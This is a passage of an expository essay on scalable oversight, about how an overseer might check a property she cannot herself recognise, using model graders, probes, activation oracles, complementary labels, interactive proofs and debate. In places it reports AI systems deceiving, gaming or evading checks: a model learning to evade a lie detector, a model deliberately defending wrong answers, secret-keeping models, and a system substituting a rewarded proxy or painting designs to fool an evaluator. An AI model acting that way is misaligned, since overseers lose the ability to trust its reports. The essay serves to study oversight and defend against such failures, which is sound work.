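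If two systems disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is much harder to interpret. Suppose two graders are each right about K on 90 per cent of designs and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82 per cent of designs, and when they agree they will be right about 99 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that 8 per cent of designs fool both graders, and their few other mistakes are independent. Each is still right 90 per cent of the time, but when they agree they are right only about 92 per cent of the time. Adding graders that are fooled by the same designs would not help.

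The overseer cannot tell from the rate of agreement whether her graders share a weakness. The two graders with the shared weakness agree on 96 per cent of designs, but so would two graders that were each right 98 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes. She needs to know either how accurate the graders are or how much their mistakes overlap, and she would normally learn both by comparing their verdicts with correct ones.

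There are good reasons to expect graders to share mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that if AI agents took over research on the safety of later AI systems, the agents' conclusions would be correlated because they share weights, training data and training methods. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe would together be much weaker evidence if they all relied on the same false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues add that pieces of evidence can depend on one another as a group even when no two are correlated, so comparing graders in pairs may not reveal the problem. They do not measure how strong these correlations are.

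Harris and colleagues had a mild version of this problem in their test of even-handedness. One Claude model wrote the slanted articles for the test, and a smaller Claude model graded the results. They warn that the grader may have favoured writing that resembled the other model's, and they treat the improvement they found only as an indication.

Suppose every available grader learned about machines from the same archive of designs, and nearly all the designs with K there also had J. The graders might then all have learned J instead of K. A grader trained on other data could expose the mistake, but the overseer doesn't know which data would separate the two properties. Different systems tend to arrive at similar concepts, which gave some hope of translating between them, but this also makes a second system less useful as an independent check.

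### Practising on properties that people can check

In all these experiments the researchers had the correct labels, which they hid from the method and then used to check whether it had worked. The overseer has to rely on such results but cannot do the same check for K.

Bowkis and colleagues examine when this is reasonable. They call the task that people want done the true task, and an easier task on which they can train a system the training proxy. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI system is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Bowkis and colleagues set out three conditions for success on the proxy to carry over:

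- Doing well on the proxy must reliably indicate doing well on the true task.
- The link between the two must survive the change from training to actual use.
- The system's performance must survive that change as well.

They worry less about the changes between training and use, because developers can go on training a system while people use it. The link between the tasks is harder to establish. If the honesty tests do not measure honesty, a system could become excellent at predicting their results and still be unable to design a better test. Nobody can measure the link directly without a way to judge performance on the true task.

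An overseer who wanted a grader for K could train one on a hundred properties that engineers recognise, each time naming a property, asking for verdicts and rewarding the correct ones. She could then ask the grader about K. If it had learned to judge by whatever property the question named, and knew what "K" stood for, it would give the right verdicts. But an evaluation simulator would have earned the same rewards in training, and training on more properties of this kind would not distinguish the two systems, because engineers recognise those properties too.

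Properties that only some people can recognise would be more informative. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research on tasks that only experts can judge. A colour-blind team could train a grader using only properties they can recognise, such as size and firmness, and then ask it which tomatoes are red. People with normal vision would check its verdicts. The grader could get these right only by judging colour, since the team's verdicts on colour would be little better than guesses. Similar experiments could use patients and doctors, or beginners and experienced programmers.

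If graders passed many tests like this, the overseer would have good evidence that graders tend to judge by the named property even where their trainers cannot. The evidence would be weaker for K than for redness, because language models have read many human descriptions of red tomatoes and probably none of K. The tests would also always concern properties that some human recognises, and nobody could say how much harder K is to judge than those.

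### When the instruction goes beyond the concepts

Even if the overseer has a system that knows what K is and does exactly what she asks, she would still be giving instructions about something she may not understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this situation by imagining that ants have arranged for humans to serve them. He leaves aside how they managed it. Serving the ants means doing what they would want by their own concepts. Seven of the humans tell the story in short memoirs, and in several of these a deadly disease threatens the ants.

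If the ants limit their human servants to things that ants understand, they lose most of the benefit. In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, but they never study disease and do not know what to do when the ants start dying. In another, they are free to study and identify a fungus as the cause, but may only take actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but this is not enough, and they are forbidden to use an antifungal treatment. Humans who may only give information do no better, because they can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infection.

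More freedom causes other problems. One group of humans gets satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so it breeds anteaters on enormous farms and releases them beside the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this and cannot understand it when it happens. Another group treats the ant hill as sacred and protects it forever, with laboratories on Mars and many other planets, but the ants can never leave Earth or live any other way. In the last memoir, a council asks what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that understood such things would be very different creatures.

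The ants never try naming in the memoirs, though it might help them. Suppose they had seen human doctors cure sick people and could say, "Give us whatever you give one another when you recover like that." That request would permit the antifungal treatment, even though no ant had a concept of infection. But the ants could not tell whether the humans were making medicine or breeding anteaters, because both would be equally mysterious to them.

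They would also be asking for something without knowing all its effects. The overseer has the same problem with K. She must have some reason to want designs with K, such as the finding that most of them run cool. If K has another effect she has no concept of, she has asked for that too. A perfectly obedient system might warn her, but only if it could explain the effect in terms she understood, or if she had told it to hold back whenever it could not.

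Conitzer does not claim that his memoirs cover every arrangement, and he thinks many researchers have more modest systems in mind, whose reasoning people could follow with enough time and help. The overseer may be able to follow the system's reasoning about K in this way, and she can at least build the machines and measure them. She will find out if designs with K start to overheat, but she will miss any effect that doesn't change her measurements, however faithfully the system follows her instructions.

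## Detecting the property inside the model without understanding it

An instrument can detect a property that its user cannot recognise. With a spectrometer, which measures how much light an object reflects at each wavelength, the buyer might find that the ratio of two readings is above 2 for every tomato in his original left tray and below 1 for every tomato in the right one. He could then sort a new crate by that ratio without seeing any difference between the tomatoes or knowing that the ratio has anything to do with colour.

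The overseer has no instrument that detects the property in a design. But the system can tell the designs apart, so she could look for the difference inside the system. A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. If the network gives different verdicts on two designs, some of its activations must differ too. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations and returns a score. One common way to build a probe is to average the activations for cases that have the property, subtract the average for cases that lack it, and use the resulting numbers as weights.

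Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for designs with K and (1, 1) for the others. The difference is (2, 0), so the probe doubles the first number and ignores the second. The threshold is 4, the score of the point halfway between the two averages. A new design with activations (2.5, 4) scores 5, so the probe classifies it as having K. Real layers produce thousands of numbers, but the method is the same. Because the probe reads activations rather than answers, it might work even when the system's answers are unreliable.

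### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks usually start from a human concept, such as refusal or sentiment, and look for activations that correspond to it. The overseer has no concept of K to start from. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose starting from the model instead. They suggest that a language model may represent and use distinctions that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts, and they call these xeno-representations.

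The proposal separates designation from interpretation. Designating a representation means specifying which internal structure is being studied, for example by giving its coordinates in a certain layer or a procedure that isolates it. Interpreting it means saying in human concepts what distinction it encodes. Researchers can designate a structure, measure it and intervene on it without knowing how to interpret it. Such a designation fixes reference, as "whatever distinction this system is tracking" did, but it also comes with a procedure for picking out the structure.

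Pierucci and colleagues look for three properties in a candidate:

- Researchers can find the structure again across a defined set of contexts.
- Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to describe it in human terms give weak or unstable results, while the structure itself stays stable.

They propose two kinds of intervention. Let Z be the internal variable and Y some consequence that researchers can measure. In steering, they add an amount δ to Z and check whether

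P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

In ablation, researchers replace Z with a reference value and again check whether the probability of Y changes. The "do" means they set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur.

Suppose the overseer finds an internal variable that is about 3 for designs with K and about 1 for the others. She could steer the system by raising the variable from 1 to 3 for a design without K and seeing whether the system moves that design to the group with K. She could ablate the variable by holding it at the same value for every design and seeing whether the system can still divide them. She would have to choose that value carefully, because if the variable is never near zero in normal use, setting it to zero might show only how the network behaves when it is broken. Pierucci and colleagues ask for a justified reference value and warn against assuming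 that zero means the representation is absent.

They also recommend comparing each intervention with changes of the same size in random directions, since a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network. Researchers should look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, using a fixed procedure, because anyone who searches through thousands of structures and outcomes will find some striking relations by chance. The outcome need not make sense to people. For example, the paper mentions a higher probability that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a".

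The third property is hard to establish, because failing to find a description does not show that none exists. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. This hardly matters to the overseer, because a detector would serve her just as well if K turned out to be an ordinary concept that nobody had thought to look for.

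All the xeno-representations in the paper are hypothetical. In one example, the same feature activates on a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. "Expectation violation" roughly covers these cases, but the feature might track something more precise that people have no concept of.

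Researchers have picked out patterns inside a chess program before they could interpret them. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, describes her team's work on AlphaZero, which searches a tree of possible moves and chooses some lines of play over others. The team looked for patterns in the program's activations that were stronger in the chosen lines than in the rejected ones, so the labels came from the program's own search. They then tested whether a second AI agent could learn each pattern from sample positions and apply it to new ones, and discarded 96 per cent of the candidates. A pattern could pass this test without anyone saying what it meant, although chess grandmasters later learned from some of those that passed.

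### How common alien concepts might be

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define "alien concepts" as concepts that a model uses and that nobody could effectively translate into human terms. They exclude concepts that people lack now but could learn with effort or a good explanation. If alien concepts were common and important, there would be little hope of explaining neural networks by their internal mechanisms. Researchers who attempt this therefore rely on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Under the strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligence. Under the weak form, they can understand most of it.

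Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that human minds may be able to understand whatever another mind of the same class understands, given enough time and good tools. They compare this to the way any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. But they don't define the class, and they say they offer no argument that the principle is true.

Alien concepts may be few. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap between a language model's concepts and ours, because the model learns mainly from human writing and developers then shape it with human instructions and preferences. Some overlap may arise even without human data. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet Kim reports some evidence that it has human chess concepts. Researchers also keep finding familiar concepts inside language models.

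The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks. Pierucci and colleagues point out that a probe needs labels, so someone has to think of a property before a probe can find it.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a network can contain more distinctions than humans can describe. Any set of internal states defines the property of belonging to that set. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many finite descriptions, so some properties have no description at all. A real network has some finite number N of possible states, which gives 2ᴺ sets, far more than anyone could describe briefly. But nearly all of these sets are arbitrary collections of states, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of them represent nothing. The argument also doesn't apply to K, because the overseer has already described K in one short sentence.

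One property like K is enough to cause her difficulty, even if alien concepts are rare. K also need not be alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. If people could learn to grasp K after ten years of study, she would still need a detector for the designs she has to judge this week.

### Naming by role and naming by detector

How much a detector helps the overseer depends on how she introduced the name. Suppose a system writes delivery plans for a haulage company, and some of its plans work far better than others for reasons nobody understands. If she says "call K whatever makes these plans succeed", she has named K by its role. A colleague then finds an internal feature that is usually active when the system writes a successful plan. Before she can use the feature to detect K, someone has to show that it tracks K. The feature might instead respond to the number of depots in the plan, which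 might correlate with success only on the routes the company has used so far.

She could instead start from the feature and say "call L the property that this feature responds to". This names L by a detector, so she can find out whether a new plan has L by running the plan through the system and measuring the feature's response. But she has no reason to want plans with L. It may be what makes plans succeed, or it may just be the use of round numbers.

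Even when a property is named by its detector, the detector can be wrong about it. On Kripke's account of "yellow", people can still be wrong about the colour in strange lighting. Similarly, if L is the property that normally activates the feature, an unusual plan might activate it without having L. The overseer could rule out such errors by defining L as activating the feature above some threshold. L would then be a fact about how this particular network reacts to a plan. Further training might change that reaction, so she would have to keep a copy of the network.

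To reward K by reading the feature, she needs K and L to be the same property. She has to discover whether they are, since she cannot make them the same by stipulation, just as physicists had to discover that what produces the sensation of heat is the motion of molecules. She could take readings for a hundred new plans, predict which will succeed, and wait for the lorries to come back. If her predictions hold up on new routes and in bad weather, she has good evidence that K is L. She can run this test only because she can observe whether a plan succeeds. If she had named K by a role whose effects she could not observe, she would have nothing to compare the readings with.

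Her original name for the property, "whatever distinction this system is tracking", also names it by a role, but K plays this role inside the system, where she can experiment. If ablating one feature leaves the system unable to reproduce its original division of the designs, while ablating other features makes no difference, she has good evidence that this feature carries K, even if she has no idea what K is. But some of the system's activations will record its decision just before it puts a design in a group, and they would pass the same test. A probe trained on those activations would keep tracking the system's decisions even if they no longer tracked K.

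### Probes on quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose verdicts can differ from the truth. They took eight language models and twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, and trained a separate version of each model on each set. The training examples had correct answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically mistaken ones when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts "43 + 25 = 78", which Alice rejects. On some sets, the models did not learn the mistakes well.

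Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The labels were the correct answers to the easiest quarter of each set, such as sums where one of the numbers was small. The model answered these questions correctly, so a probe could have learned to detect either the correct answer or the model's own answer. A probe that had learned to detect the model's answer would repeat Bob's mistakes on Bob's questions.

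The best type of probe scored an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained and tested on Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores. Training had only slightly adjusted these models' weights. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead, the share recovered fell from 76 to 69 per cent in a comparison that left out the largest model.

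Probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as at its best layer. The overseer could apply this rule without knowing the answer to any hard case, and it might help her avoid a detector that merely records the system's decisions. But she would have to trust that the rule carries over from familiar questions to K.

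She could train a probe using labels from the original division of the designs. If the system later began to sort by J because J earns more reward, but still worked out whether each design has K, the probe might continue to detect K, just as the probes in this experiment continued to detect the correct answers when the models gave Bob's. She could then notice a substitution that she could not detect from the system's verdicts alone. The probe would be less useful if the system had stopped computing K. Similarly, a probe in the visual system of the buyer's sorter could show which tomatoes are green even if the sorter had taken a bribe, but not if her eyesight had failed.

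Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needed no examples of untruthful answers. They recorded the scores that probes on all the layers gave to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's scores departed from the usual pattern. With the best probes, the alarm distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such an alarm could warn the overseer that the system was reaching its verdicts in an unusual way, but it would not show her which designs had K.

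Training the probes themselves without labels worked less well. Two methods search for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Trained on Alice's easy questions, each method recovered 54 per cent of the gap. Trained on all the questions, including the hard ones, they recovered 15 and 36 per cent. Both methods also needed a few labels to determine which end of the direction meant "true". Without labels, an overseer might get a detector that sorts designs into the right two groups but doesn't show which group has K.

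### When a probe tracks a correlate

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann object that a probe may track something that only correlates with the property in its training data. For example, a probe for true statements might respond to statements that most people believe. The difficulty of telling J from K therefore applies to the probe as well as the system.

In lie detection, the objection applies to how researchers define the labels. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses data in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answers correctly. A probe trained on these labels might detect lies, or only instructions to deceive. To find out which, the study also tests its probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data.

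Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors: two probes, a classifier that used the probabilities a model assigns to words, and a judge that read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. When researchers only prompted models to lie, all four did better on more capable models, across 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained so that they believed the opposite of what they said, and verified these hidden beliefs in the models' chain of thought. On these 13 models, every detector except the judge did much worse. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), partly because Cooney's checks favoured models whose beliefs showed in their chain of thought.

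Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Mallen and colleagues had more success with probes on their quirky models. A probe that works on one kind of false answer may therefore fail on another, so an overseer should not assume that her probe for K will pass a new test because it passed an earlier one.

Experiments on the activations can answer part of the objection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, give three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model do worse at its task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the property. If researchers copy the pattern from a case that has the property into one that lacks it, the model should become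 more likely to treat the second case as having the property. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which internal features correlated with recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed.

These conditions would exclude a feature that accompanies K but that the system ignores, though not a correlate that the system relies on. A probe meant to detect truth could meet all three conditions while detecting "what most people believe", if the model used that to answer questions. This is less of a worry for the overseer, because she stipulated that K is whatever the system relied on when it divided the designs, so if her interventions find that, they have found K. But the same feature may respond to something else in new designs. And if she rewards the system for the detector's reading, training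 can break the reading's link to K, since *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) demonstrates that a model can learn to evade a detector.

### Training a new word into a model

A detector gives readings but does not explain them. One way to look for an explanation is to teach the model a word for the property and ask it what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its embedding until the request "Give me a [new word] answer" produced the kind of answer they wanted.

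The labels came from a stronger language model, which wrote 2,100 sample answers for each of seven simple concepts, such as short, flattering or wrong answers. Gemma's ordinary answers served as the contrast. On average, the new word moved Gemma 92 per cent of the way from its ordinary behaviour to the behaviour shown in the samples.

Gemma could often describe the new words, although its training included no descriptions of them. To check a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. Another model wrote long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. On average, these moved Gemma's behaviour 83 per cent of the way to the behaviour the new word produced, compared with 39 per cent for the best single-word synonym for each concept.

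Some synonyms made no sense to people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that stood for single-sentence answers, it offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" then cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length for another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. An overseer given "lack" as an explanation could confirm that it worked without learning anything about brevity. A model also can't always describe a word it has learned. One new word made Gemma overuse "like" as much as the samples did, but the long description of that word moved behaviour only 32 per cent of the way there.

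Another concept in this work is closer to K. An answer counted as "likely" if Gemini assigned it a higher probability than a reference answer. People can understand this definition, but they cannot reliably tell which of two answers is "likely" by reading them, so the labels came from Gemini's own probabilities. Gemma gave "likely" answers 28 per cent of the time when it saw five examples in its prompt, and 67 per cent of the time when it had learned a word for the concept. A system can therefore learn a word for a property that people cannot recognise, as long as something supplies the labels. For K, the original division could supply a small number of labels. The overseer could get more from a detector, but the system would then learn the detector's mistakes along with K.

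### Asking another model to read the activations

The overseer could also ask a second model what the activations mean. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. Each prompt contains placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At the placeholders, they rescale the other model's activations to match the oracle's and add the two together.

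The oracles learned from about a million examples, with labels from three sources. For questions about a model's instructions, the labels came from synthetic conversations in which researchers knew the instructions. Yes-or-no questions and their answers came from seven existing collections of labelled text. In the remaining examples, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations, so the text provided the answers.

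The researchers tested one oracle on 20 versions of Gemma, each trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. A second oracle, trained for the larger model Llama-3.3-70B, had to identify hidden instructions that the model was following, and scored 59 per cent, against 52. The researchers could count these successes because they already knew the secrets. Neither oracle's training had included activations from models trained to keep secrets, so both had learned something more general than their training tasks.

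In another test, Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training. The oracle could identify the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice. An overseer could try something similar by subtracting the average activations for designs without K from those for designs with K, and asking the oracle what the difference represents. If people have a concept of K, the oracle might name it, and the overseer could check the answer by using it to sort the original designs herself. If people have no such concept, the oracle's answer could at best be a near miss, as "expectation violation" was for the imaginary feature.

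She might instead train an oracle to answer "Does this design have K?", using the original division as labels. The oracle would then work like an elaborate probe, and any J that fits those labels could mislead it in the same way. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. An oracle that did this with designs would recover the file's contents and make its own judgment of the design. The overseer would then have another grader but still not know what the system had registered about the design.

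## How much checking ability is enough

Model graders and internal detectors can both produce verdicts that depend on K, but the overseer has to decide how far to trust those verdicts. This would be easy if she recognised K herself. Since she does not, it matters how close to full recognition she needs to get.

The name "K" becomes useful for oversight once the overseer also has a procedure whose results depend on whether a case has K, and knows which results are evidence of K. The procedure can be quite weak, but its uses depend on the kind of ability it gives her.

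### Five abilities

In rough order of difficulty, an overseer might be able to do the following:

1. Rule out some cases that lack K. Suppose the buyer reads in a seed catalogue that a certain ribbed variety of tomato stays green when ripe. He can feel the ribs, so he can reject those tomatoes, though he knows nothing more about the rest.
2. Rank two cases better than chance. If tomatoes with K tend to smell stronger, the buyer can pick the likelier of two. Comparisons like this were enough to teach a robot to do a backflip. But they do not reveal whether either tomato has K, so he could not refuse a crate in which none did.
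3. Judge single cases. The buyer could then pay the apprentice for each correct tomato, count the tomatoes with K in a crate and turn away a bad delivery.
4. Follow a proof that a case qualifies. The overseer could then accept designs that she could not have judged unaided, because the system would find the proof and she would only have to check it.
5. Notice substitution as conditions change. She could then go on relying on a system after further training, or when new kinds of design arrive.

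Even an overseer who can only rule some cases out is better off than one who cannot check at all. Suppose half of all designs have K, and the overseer can reject 40 per cent of the designs that lack it without ever rejecting one that has it. Out of 100 designs she rejects 20, and 50 of the remaining 80 have K, so the proportion rises from 50 to 62.5 per cent. But she treats the 30 remaining designs that lack K the same as the 50 that have it, so training on her rejections would not favour K among the designs she lets through.

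A person can have one of these abilities without another. Someone who is shown that 83 × 97 = 8,051 can follow this proof that 8,051 is not prime, even if she couldn't tell from the number alone. A person who lifts two parcels can often tell which is heavier without knowing whether either weighs more than 20 kilograms. The child with the litmus paper judges single liquids well, but may go on sorting just as confidently with a spoiled batch of paper. The overseer can have the system sort the original files again and notice some substitutions that way, even without being able to judge any new design.

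### What noise costs

Suppose the overseer judges one design at a time, each verdict is right with probability q, and her errors are independent of everything else about the design. She gives a reward of +1 when she judges that the design has K, and −1 when she judges that it lacks K. A design with K then earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, and a design without K earns −(2q − 1). With perfect verdicts the averages would be +1 and −1, so her errors multiply the gap between them by 2q − 1.

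A smaller gap means training needs more data. Suppose a learner tests whether some feature of the designs goes with K. It multiplies each reward by +1 if the design has the feature and by −1 if it does not, then averages the results. If perfect verdicts would give an average of r, the overseer's verdicts give (2q − 1)r. When r is small, the individual results vary about as much in both cases, and the uncertainty in an average of n results is proportional to 1/√n. The learner therefore needs 1/(2q − 1)² times as many labels to detect the link as reliably as it would with perfect verdicts.

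| Chance that a verdict is right | Share of the reward gap that remains | Labels needed to match 400 perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 625 (about 1.6 times as many) |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1,600 (4 times) |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 10,000 (25 times) |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

Xing's result about inattentive raters had the same form. Verdicts that are right 50 per cent of the time carry no information about K, and by the data processing inequality no later step can recover any. Below 50 per cent, the verdicts carry information again, but in the reverse direction. Verdicts that are right 40 per cent of the time are as informative as those that are right 60 per cent of the time, but only to someone who knows they are usually wrong.

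This is encouraging for an overseer with a weak ability and plenty of time. But she has to establish that she is better than chance, which she could do by testing herself on original designs she has not studied. If she judges 100 of them, guessing would give an average score of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 60 would be suggestive but not conclusive.

The calculation depends heavily on her errors being independent. Suppose instead that she misjudges every design with a painted casing and judges all others correctly. If 10 per cent of designs are painted, and K is as common among them as among the rest, she is right 90 per cent of the time and the overall reward gap is 0.8 of the perfect one, the same as with random errors at q = 0.9. A learner with enough labels can work out the right verdict for every type of design when her errors are random. But if she always misjudges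 painted designs, it learns to reverse the verdict on them, and more labels only reinforce this.

Repeating the judgement does not help either. Taking the majority of three verdicts would raise her accuracy from 90 to 97 per cent if her errors were independent, but she would get a painted design wrong all three times. Such consistent errors are the learnable mistakes in the first theorem of Friedl and colleagues, under which a capable system matches the evaluator instead of the truth. A system that designs the machines could also get full marks for a design without K by painting it.

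### Experts who can only rule answers out

Ruling out wrong answers is sometimes enough to measure how often a system is right. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that cut across several specialisms. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. They use multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist's field, and ask a randomly chosen specialist whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A yes identifies the correct option, while a no gives a complementary label, which identifies one wrong option.

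Suppose there are four options, and the system's accuracy is A. A correct answer never coincides with the option the specialist ruled out. A wrong answer is one of three wrong options, and the specialist ruled out one of those three at random, so a wrong answer avoids the ruled-out option two times in three. The share of answers that avoid it is therefore

w = A + ⅔(1 − A) = (A + 2)/3,

which rearranges to

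A = 3w − 2.

If 90 per cent of a system's answers avoid the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is 70 per cent, and nobody has to know the correct answer to any question. However, any random error in the measured share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option becomes three times as large in the accuracy estimate. To match the precision of ordinary labels, the researchers need 1 + 2/A times as many complementary labels, where A is the system's accuracy. That is 5 times as many for a system that is right half the time and 3.5 times as many for one that is right 80 per cent of the time.

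On a set of medical examination questions, a language model's accuracy, estimated from 300 complementary labels, averaged 92.7 per cent over three runs, the same as with the full answer key. The standard deviation within a run was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels. The estimate was much worse when the task was to assign financial reports to one of 16 industries. Complementary labels gave 10.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Combining the two kinds of label usually gave the steadiest estimates.

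Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels as a training signal. Two programs searched for better ways of combining calls to language models and kept those that scored well on the labels. The combinations they found beat hand-designed ones on hard science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts, though the researchers tried two ways of scoring and reported the better one. No specialists took part, and the researchers produced the complementary labels from answer keys, so the experiments do not show how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease.

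The scheme needs a specialist for every option, and nobody is a specialist in K. Suppose engineers can recognise three types of design and K is the fourth option. Nobody can rule K out, so a system that always answers "K" will never choose an option that someone has ruled out, and the formula will give it an accuracy of 100 per cent. Only cases where an engineer recognises the type she specialises in would show that the system is wrong.

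The overseer could do better by showing each design to all three engineers. If they all say no, the design has K by elimination. This would work even for a property that no human could ever grasp, provided that every design belongs to exactly one of the four groups. She would need some reason to believe that, because if there is a fifth group that nobody recognises, she will wrongly count its designs as having K.

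### Questioning a system one check at a time

Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and computer scientists have built the theory of interactive proofs on this difference. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) adapt this in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* to a person who questions a language model without seeing its internal workings.

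The main example is a conference organiser whose model claims that its schedule has no conflicts. Before asking the model anything, she lists the J requirements the schedule must meet, such as that Lee's two sessions do not overlap. In each round, she picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with her records. If the schedule contains a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing it, whatever the model answers.

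The organiser can make mistakes too. Suppose a false claim would pass a correctly performed check with probability at most f, and she performs each check correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then passes with probability at most

p = 1 − c(1 − f).

She keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/p after every pass. She rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the model follows. A true claim is less protected against wrongful rejection, because every extra round gives the model another chance to answer badly and the organiser another chance to make a mistake.

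She may need a discouraging number of checks. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, p is 0.991 and she needs 332 passes, which is more work than going through the whole list three times.

Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. Suppose a model gives a table C as the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. A person can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time. In an example with five such tests, Zhang and colleagues calculate a chance of at most 3.3 per cent of accepting a wrong answer and at least 91.1 per cent of accepting a correct one. Multiplying the tables in full, with the same total effort, gives 6.2 and 93.8 per cent, which misses their target of 5 per cent for wrong answers. These results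 depend on assumed figures for human reliability, and full multiplication would also meet the target if it were somewhat less taxing than they assumed.

Their experiments used language models in both roles. On 198 difficult science questions, one model deliberately defended a wrong answer, and the smaller model questioning it accepted that answer 6.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers also told the first model that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, acceptance rose to 9.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On a harder examination, where the first model was trying to answer correctly, the smaller model accepted 32.1 per cent of its wrong initial answers unchanged, and only 25.0 per cent of its correct ones. The questioning models followed no prescribed checks, so nothing guaranteed that their questions would expose an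 error.

The organiser can compare two times without taking in the whole schedule, and an overseer could check facts about a design without grasping K. But someone has to show that a design without K would fail the checks with some known probability, and Zhang and colleagues leave this to whoever applies their method. For the schedule, this follows from the definition of "no conflicts", but the overseer has no definition of K to derive it from. The method therefore suits a property that people can define but cannot check all at once. It could work for a property beyond human grasp only if the overseer had independent reason to think that the results of the checks depended on that property.

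### Debate and rewinding

A second prover might also help the verifier. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from that proposal. Two debaters could see a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not. One debater claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, and the judge chose between the claims after four or six pixels.

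In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions that would take far too long to work out alone. But this depends on one debater arguing for the truth. If both debaters had learned J instead of K from the same archive of designs, which might happen, neither would argue for the truth when J and K differed. A dishonest debater may also construct an argument so tangled that an honest one cannot find the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

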